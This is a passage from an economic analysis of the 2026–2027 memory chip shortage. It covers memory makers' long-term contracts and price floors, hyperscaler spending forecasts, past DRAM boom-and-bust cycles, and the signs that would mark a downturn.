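Supply growth of 25% might not be enough to ease the shortage. Micron expects data centers to receive more than twice as much memory in 2026 as in 2024, or growth of at least 41% a year. If data centers take 70% of all memory, the share MUFG cites, and their purchases keep growing at 41% while everyone else's stay level, total demand would grow by 29% in 2027.

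### What the makers expect

In September, Mehrotra said supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that Micron could not see when the market would return to balance. Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

These companies know their order books best, but they also gain from the forecasts, because a buyer who expects four more years of shortage is more willing to sign a five-year contract. Swain notes that earlier industry forecasts had supply and demand balancing in 2028.

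SK hynix's construction plans are more cautious than its forecast. It is building the shells of its Yongin and M17 factories early but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company can therefore stop if the shortage ends early, and a factory's planned opening date can slip when prices weaken.

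### Long-term agreements

Memory makers have used the shortage to sign much stricter contracts than is usual in their industry. The table shows where these contracts stood after the makers reported results in September and October 2026.

| | Micron | SK hynix | Samsung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements | 26 | 14 customers | 10 customers, with 10 more in talks |
| Usual length | Five years | Five years | Five years, on a rolling basis |
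| Coverage | At least 35% of revenue to 2030 (expected) | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | 60–70% of capacity in 2030 (target) |
| Security from buyers | $32 billion, mostly cash deposits | Deposits | Large prepayments |

Micron's agreements are "take or pay", which means the customer must pay for a fixed volume even if it no longer wants the memory. In the largest agreements, the price generally moves with the market between a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling is the market price of April to June 2026. The ceiling applies only to existing products, so Micron can negotiate a higher price for new types of memory.

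Micron has not published the price floor, but its statements allow an estimate. In June it said the floor would keep its gross margin well above the highest peak of past cycles, about 61% in 2018. Its gross margin in the quarter to May was 85%, so costs were 15% of the price. If costs stay the same, a 61% margin requires a price of about 38% of that quarter's level, and the floor must be higher than that.

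The contracts' minimum value gives a second estimate of the price floor. In June, Micron had 16 agreements covering about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume to 2030. At average prices for the quarter ending in May, that volume would bring in about $38 billion a year, or $172 billion over four and a half years. Micron put the minimum revenue from 14 of the agreements at about $100 billion, or 58% of that total. If volumes grow by 15% a year, the share drops to 42%. The floor is therefore probably around half of the ceiling.

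Suppose a contract sets a price ceiling of $100 and a floor of $50. If the market price rises to $130, the buyer pays $100. If it falls to $30, the buyer pays $50. A hyperscaler that bought half its memory under this contract and half at market prices would pay an average of $115 when the market price is $130 and $40 when it is $30. The agreements reduce what buyers pay during the shortage, but they also make those buyers wait longer for low prices.

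A buyer that wants less memory has few good options. Fortune (2026) reports that customers who walk away from Micron's agreements lose their deposits. Those who stay get the money back, mostly in the second half of the term. S&P Global (2026) describes the $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron can legally enforce, but by June customers had promised $22 billion in security, or 22% of that minimum. By Micron's September call, the security had risen to $32 billion and the minimum to about $150 billion, which put the share at 21%. For the rest, Micron would have to rely on the courts or on the customer's wish to keep buying from it. In a severe slump, the two sides might well renegotiate.

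A memory maker that is reported to have "sold out" for years ahead may be counting purchases that customers can still drop at no cost. SK hynix said it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, but that included purchases still under discussion. Its signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

### The hyperscalers' purchase commitments

Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, not counting another $152 billion of obligations that Fitzgerald lists, including leases that have not yet begun. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's commitments at $811 billion in August. If that figure and the $924 billion count the same things, the commitments grew by $113 billion in about a quarter.

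Alphabet does not say how much of its commitments is for memory, but the memory makers' contracts can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Micron earns about 23% of the three large makers' combined memory revenue, and its agreements guarantee it about $150 billion. If Samsung and SK hynix had agreements in proportion, the three would have about $650 billion of guaranteed revenue from all their customers, including phone and car makers. Even if Alphabet accounted for 30% of that, memory would be $195 billion, or 21% of its commitments.

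The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Samsung and SK hynix have put more of their output under contract than Micron has, and because Alphabet may expect to pay more than the minimum price. But memory is very unlikely to make up most of the $924 billion.

Adding Nvidia's commitments to the hyperscalers' would count the HBM in its processors twice.

### Spending in 2027: price and volume

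The big four have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four companies is likely, about 37% more than their 2026 forecasts. TrendForce forecasts $1.3 trillion for nine American and Chinese companies, a 47% increase. SK hynix expects cloud companies' capex worldwide to grow by more than 60%.

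Part of that growth will come from higher prices. If hyperscalers buy 27% more memory, in line with TrendForce's supply forecast, and memory takes the same share of their capex as in 2026, the spending forecasts imply the price increases below.

| Forecast for 2027 | Growth in capex | Calculation | Implied rise in the average price of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitzgerald (big four) | 37% | 1.37 ÷ 1.27 | 8% |
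| TrendForce (nine companies) | 47% | 1.47 ÷ 1.27 | 16% |
| SK hynix (cloud companies worldwide) | 60% or more | 1.60 ÷ 1.27 | 26% or more |

Even if ordinary DRAM stays at its late-2026 price, its average price will be 27% higher in 2027 than in 2026, so buying 27% more of it would cost 61% more. Under the two lower forecasts, memory's share of capex would have to rise from 30% to about 35% using Fitzgerald's figure and 33% using TrendForce's. TrendForce's own 68% share for 2027 would require memory prices to rise by about 67% on average.

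The increase in HBM prices is the most certain. Samsung and SK hynix have finished negotiating their HBM sales for 2027, and Micron has agreed terms for most of its supply at much higher prices than in 2026. If ordinary memory became cheaper in early 2027, hyperscalers would still pay the same for that HBM unless they or Nvidia persuaded the makers to reopen the contracts.

SK hynix also expects the electrical power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027. But a company can secure power long before it installs servers. Cloud companies will not be able to fill all of that capacity with servers in the same year unless memory makers can supply far more memory than they expect to.

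### Has the cycle of boom and bust ended?

Memory prices have collapsed after every earlier boom. The table uses DRAMeXchange's contract price for a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, except in the last row, which uses the price of ordinary DRAM in general.

| Boom | Rise | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2018 | More than doubled | From $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 in December 2019, or 66% |
| 2021 | From $2.85 to $4.10, or 44% | To $1.30 by September 2023, or 68% |
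| 2025–2026 | About sixfold | |

Both price falls began when customers used memory they already had instead of buying more. Cloud companies bought more than they needed during 2018, then cut their orders. PC and phone makers did the same in late 2021 and 2022, as pandemic demand faded. The factories kept running, so prices fell much faster than memory use did. Most of the 2018–2019 fall took only ten months.

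Memory makers argue that this boom differs from earlier ones, and they have some good evidence. Their customers have paid deposits and accepted minimum volumes, so they are less free to stop ordering. Output is also harder to increase because new types of HBM take up more of each wafer. Micron expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to rise, whereas in earlier cycles falling costs allowed makers to keep cutting prices. Vellante (2026) argues in *Micron's memory boom* that a lasting change in the industry and an ordinary boom can happen at the same time.

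Rising costs cannot explain 2026's prices, though. Micron's gross margin in the quarter to early September was 87%, so costs were 13% of the price. Micron could cover a one-fifth rise in costs by raising prices less than 3%. Scarcity accounts for nearly all of the rest of the price, and that part can disappear quickly. If prices fell by two thirds, as they did in the last two cycles, Micron's gross margin would be about 61%, equal to its 2018 record. Ordinary DRAM would still cost about twice as much as in July to September 2025.

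The demand makers report may also be inflated. SK hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Suppose a customer needs 90 units and three makers can each supply 30. If the customer expects each maker to deliver only half of what it orders, it will order 60 from each. Every maker then sees demand at twice its supply, although the customer will get exactly what it needs. SK hynix says the volumes under discussion come from customers' specific purchasing plans and are very likely to turn into sales, but plans made during a shortage can include extra units in case suppliers deliver less than the customer orders.

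Dependence on a few buyers is a larger risk than it was in 2018. Data centers now take most of the world's memory, and three of the big four had negative free cash flow in July to September 2026. Ganglani reports a Bank of Korea estimate that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut infrastructure spending.

The cycle has probably become slower and less severe for memory under contract, but not for the rest. About half of SK hynix's capacity is outside its agreements. When contracted buyers must take their full volumes, any cut in their total orders falls entirely on the uncontracted half. If total demand dropped by 10% and half of it was fixed by contract, demand for the other half would drop by 20%. Market prices could therefore fall faster than before, while the average price hyperscalers pay falls more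 slowly.

### What buyers can do

Buyers can use less memory in each machine. Micron says using less DRAM per server helped the industry make more servers than expected in 2026, with unit growth in the high teens instead of the low double digits. This lowers the cost of each server but frees no memory, because buyers put the memory they save into additional machines.

Some HBM customers also plan to move from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of eight. If each chip in the newer generation holds a third more data, a stack of eight holds only 11% less than the old stack of 12 and uses a third fewer chips. SK hynix says customers want to build more AI processors from a limited supply of HBM, and it does not expect the change to hurt its business.

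Software can also reduce the need for memory. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about a terabyte of memory to store them at eight bits each, or half that at four bits. The lower precision can make the model less accurate. It can also make the model cheap enough to run that people use it more, which adds to demand for memory.

Reusing old memory modules reduces the need for new ones slightly. A connection standard called CXL lets new servers use DDR4 modules from retired servers, although modules connected this way respond more slowly than memory attached directly to the processor. The supply is limited to what companies installed years ago, when servers held less memory, and the modules become available only when companies retire those servers.

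Hyperscalers can also design their own AI processors, but these still need HBM, so the saving comes from Nvidia's margin rather than from memory.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main alternative to the three large suppliers, but American hyperscalers have legal and political reasons to avoid it. From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT's chips, which is a problem for cloud companies with government customers. CXMT can still help hyperscalers indirectly, because each module it sells to a Chinese PC or phone maker leaves one more for other buyers. US export controls on chipmaking equipment limit how quickly it can expand.

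The remaining option is to wait. Suppose a $120,000 server contains $40,000 of memory and earns $35,000 a year after running costs. If memory becomes 30% cheaper within a year, waiting that year saves $12,000 but gives up $35,000 of income. The buyer recovers some of that income later, because the server will also be retired a year later, but by then newer machines will probably have lowered rental prices. Waiting makes sense mainly for a company that doubts it will have customers for the server or has no building ready for it.

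### Falling sales of phones and PCs

High prices push other buyers out of the market, and the memory they would have used goes to data centers. In February 2026, the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13% that year. By June, it expected the average PC to cost 17% more than in 2025, according to Swain. Micron forecast in June that unit sales of phones and PCs would fall, but that the industry's revenue would grow because the remaining buyers were choosing more expensive devices.

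Samsung's phone business expects the market for cheap phones to shrink most again in 2027. That limits how much memory is freed, because a cheap phone contains much less than an expensive one. Revenue figures don't help estimate the amount freed, since they can rise while the industry uses less memory.

If phones and PCs use 20% of all memory and that amount falls by 13%, 2.6% of the total is freed. In the earlier example, data center growth required 29% more memory, so the drop in device sales would offset about a tenth of that increase. Total demand would still grow by about 26%, roughly in line with SK hynix's forecast for DRAM supply, so the shortage would stop getting worse but would not shrink.

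Some of these sales would return if memory became cheaper. People who postponed replacing a phone or PC would buy one, and manufacturers would stop reducing the memory in each device. This would slow a fall in prices, but phones and PCs are now too small a part of the market to stop it if data centers cut their orders.

### The first signs of a turn

Chipmakers' share prices often move before memory prices, but they also give false alarms. SK hynix reported record profit in late October, when its shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, and they rose 10.9% that day. Samsung's shares fell the next day, even though it had also reported record profit, because investors doubted the boom would last, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). Memory orders, prices and inventories are better evidence. If the next downturn resembles the last two, its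 signs will appear in roughly this order.

| Sign | Position in the latest available figures |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Hyperscalers stop stockpiling and ask for later deliveries | American cloud companies were still building up stocks in April to June |
| 2. The spot price of server memory falls below the contract price | In November the spot price of older DDR4 was drifting down but was still 63–70% above contract |
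| 3. Contract prices stop rising, then fall | Ordinary DRAM was rising by 10–15% a quarter at the end of 2026 |
| 4. The makers' own stocks grow | Micron held $8.6 billion of inventory in May, little more than nine months earlier |
| 5. Makers postpone equipment, and buyers ask for lower minimum prices | In the autumn makers planned to invest more in 2027, and some buyers wanted longer contracts |

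Micron (2026) publishes the inventory figure in its quarterly results. It records inventory at cost, so the figure does not rise just because the selling price does.

The big four will probably give their first figures for 2027 capex in late January and February. A forecast below what investors expect could be an early sign of weaker demand, but it could also reflect cheaper memory. If a company planned to spend $60 billion on memory and the price fell by a quarter, it could cut its forecast by $15 billion and still install the same number of servers.

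Hyperscalers' average memory costs would fall last, because these companies would first use up memory they had bought at higher prices. Their contracts would also keep them paying the minimum price on agreed volumes, in many cases until 2030.
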